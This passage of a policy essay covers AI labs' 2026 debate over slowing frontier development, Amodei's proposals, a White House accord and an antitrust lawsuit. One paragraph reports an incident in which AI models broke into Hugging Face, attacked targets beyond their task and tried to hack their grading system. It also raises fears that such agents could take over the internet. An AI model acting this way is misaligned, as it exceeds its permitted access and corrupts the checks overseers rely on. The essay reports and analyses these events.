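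Job candidates can also put pressure on a company by declining to join it. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He considers this a large part of what he calls a race to the top, in which labs compete to be responsible.

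Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so nobody can check how often this has worked. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for. Rivals might then overestimate how much candidates care about it. This would be preference falsification in favour of restraint, and Mowshowitz thinks its effects are usually good, though he doesn't love it.

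Amodei raises a more serious objection to the whole strategy. He concedes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices, but says that being ahead also speeds up the field. If a lab has to race to influence its rivals, they may copy its speed as well as its precautions.

### A second text in July

A company that is isolated over one statement can look for allies on another. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter and one day after Amodei explained why Anthropic had not signed that letter. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), 1,224 a day later (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison). Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

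The signatories warned that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that each faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories did not say that a slowdown was already necessary.

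This made the letter easy to endorse. Even a lab with much to lose from criticising open-weight models lost almost nothing by asking for tools it might never use. OpenAI, which had signed the earlier letter, endorsed this one as a company too, and so did Anthropic.

The July letter is weaker evidence of employee dissent than the February one. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Amodei signed the letter himself. Employees take little risk by signing a text that their chief executive likes, whereas half of the February signatories chose to stay anonymous.

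No lab slowed down because of the July letter, which had not asked any lab to. The letter mainly let senior people at rival companies see in public that they shared a worry. Altman also said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development.

### From a pause to pacing

Others called for a slowdown before Anthropic supported one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the labs carried on. Elon Musk signed it and founded xAI the same year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Until recently, then, Anthropic was part of the majority, and the minority was mostly academics, campaigners and other sceptics outside the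 labs.

Amodei says two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The models attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, similarly misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

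His essay appeared on 12 September, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Events like these can bring rivals into agreement without any of them persuading the others. A company can say that the facts have changed, which is much less embarrassing than admitting that its critics were right in 2023. But events also make it harder to judge the holdout's influence, because every lab sees them at about the same time. Altman was already talking about the need for pacing six weeks before Amodei's essay, so the essay probably didn't change his mind, though it gave him an occasion to agree publicly.

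### What Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The easiest agreement would be a ban on narrow uses such as building biological weapons, and the hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

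Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. He said the second would need government support for some kinds of coordination, and that pacing does not mean halting training. Three rivals expressed agreement the same day, but not all to the same thing.

| Leader | What he endorsed | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to pace the frontier, and evaluators inside labs | To admit evaluators with employee-like access |
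| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay as the right path forward, which he linked to his own proposal for a standards body | No specific step reported |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | No specific step reported |

Of the three, Altman went furthest. He wrote "we will do the same" about evaluators, according to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Two days later he said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also welcomed a federal framework for safety requirements. But none of them is reported to have accepted a specific limit on how fast his company would improve its models.

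Their agreement in September is therefore not an endorsement of Amodei's November plan, which is much more specific and would turn pacing into law. He wants the federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says complying with those rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". The accusation has some force, because a leader that slows everyone equally keeps its lead, and Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. But a company seeking protection would normally ask Congress to override state laws and limit its liability. Amodei opposes broad overrides of state law and any limit on liability. His essay is more convincing on this point than Anthropic's leaked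 draft bill, which would have overridden much state law.

President Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in September, wondering why the industry's leaders would want regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules are unlikely to both entrench these companies and ruin them. Which result is more likely depends on details such as size thresholds and audit fees, which neither Trump nor Sacks addressed in his complaint.

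### Agreement and conduct

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page, voluntary pact that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at each company, including checks by outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

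The companies accepted something like Amodei's first step within three weeks, at least on paper. Basu summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down. Outside evaluators were the easiest part of the plan to accept, because a lab can let them in and still release its next model on schedule.

Anthropic, which had made the proposal, changed its conduct most clearly. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators and was trying a short waiting period before using new models in its own research. When Amodei describes progress elsewhere in the industry, he cites the accord but names no rival that has let evaluators in.

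OpenAI postponed going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. This may be a real sacrifice, since public shareholders put more pressure on a company to grow. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was not giving up the money it needed to operate. On the day it signed the accord, it announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

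It is too early to tell whether any rival is improving its models more slowly than it would have otherwise. Labs take months to develop a model, so most of those released that autumn were under way before the essay appeared. Researchers could compare the gaps between releases before and after September 2026, but a longer gap might only mean that a training run had failed. Records of when a lab had planned to release a model, and why it changed the date, would be much better evidence. Embedded evaluators might be able to see these records.

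### What rivals may agree to

Antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A standard example is an agreement between competitors to produce less, because buyers then pay more or get less.

Companies may generally lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned for laws against truckers. A lab can also slow down alone, and others can decide independently to follow it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court held that plaintiffs who allege parallel conduct must also allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

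A good motive does little to protect companies from antitrust law once they have agreed to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court said, in effect, that Congress had chosen competition, and that companies could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

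In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay equipment that would reduce smog. The carmakers settled that year without a trial. Amodei's slowdown is meant to protect public health, which that alleged delay harmed. But the first Trump administration also investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California in 2019 to cut emissions more than federal rules were going to require. It closed the investigation in early 2020 without taking action. Rivals that join a cautious holdout may therefore face an antitrust investigation by officials who dislike their policy.

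Amodei wrote that the government did not need to take part in discussions between labs but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin discussions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had said at a recent hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

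### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages and an order ending any such agreement, and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

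The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It does cite a 15 September statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

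*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own and don't object if the companies jointly ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

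The plaintiffs allege an unusual harm. Subscribers pay partly for a stream of improvements, so they get less for their money if the improvements slow while the price stays the same. The plaintiffs concede that this has not yet shown up in products. If the case gets that far, they will have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, which nobody can observe directly.

The companies' best defence may be that they didn't agree on anything definite. Musk's three words set no limit on his company's models, and the one step Altman promised to copy does not restrict output. But a company that argues this successfully also gives its critics good evidence that its endorsement was empty. The joint work that Lehane described could matter more than the public statements, depending on what the companies discussed.

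As of 3 October, none of the four had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. The court has not certified a class, and the allegations remain unproven.

Even if the suit fails, it could discourage employees from continuing to support minority positions. The plaintiffs cite "Pacing the Frontier" as evidence that the coordination began in July. After reading the complaint, a company lawyer may well advise senior staff not to sign the next such letter.

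### Labs that disagree with the slowdown

The new agreement is also a joint position, and a lab could sincerely oppose it, perhaps because it fears that China will take the lead or that useful medical discoveries will come later. It would face the same suspicion about its motives that Anthropic faced in July, this time for seeming reckless. Karpf objects to any self-regulation by the industry, and a dissenting lab would have particular reason to agree with him because its competitors would be setting the limits.

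There is little sign of such pressure so far. Most large American labs have signed the accord or praised the essay, but neither document requires them to slow down by any stated amount. The pressure would grow if the labs agreed on a real limit. Enforcing it would also be legally dangerous. For example, if the labs persuaded suppliers not to rent computing power to a lab that refused the limit, courts can treat that as an illegal boycott.

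A law would also bind the dissenting lab, and more firmly than any letter. But the lab could argue against the bill in public, legislators who don't compete with it would decide, and it could challenge the law in court. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have a good reason to prefer legislation, even though a private agreement would be quicker.

Amodei's own signature on the accord suggests how hard a joint position can be to refuse. In July he kept his name off a letter because he disputed its claims about safety. He signed the accord in September even though he thought it did too little, at a White House event with his main rivals and a president who had been mocking him. He may have signed simply because it called for evaluators, as he had. He also said publicly that it was insufficient, so this was not preference falsification.

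Insincere signatures would damage a slowdown more than they damaged the open-weights letter. A company that privately disliked that letter could sign it without putting the other signatories at a disadvantage. But a lab that promises to slow down and secretly carries on gains on every rival that keeps the promise, like the lab that gets a payoff of 5 by being the only one to accept the Pentagon's terms. Supporters of a slowdown are therefore better off with an open refusal, which they can plan around, than with a signature they cannot verify.
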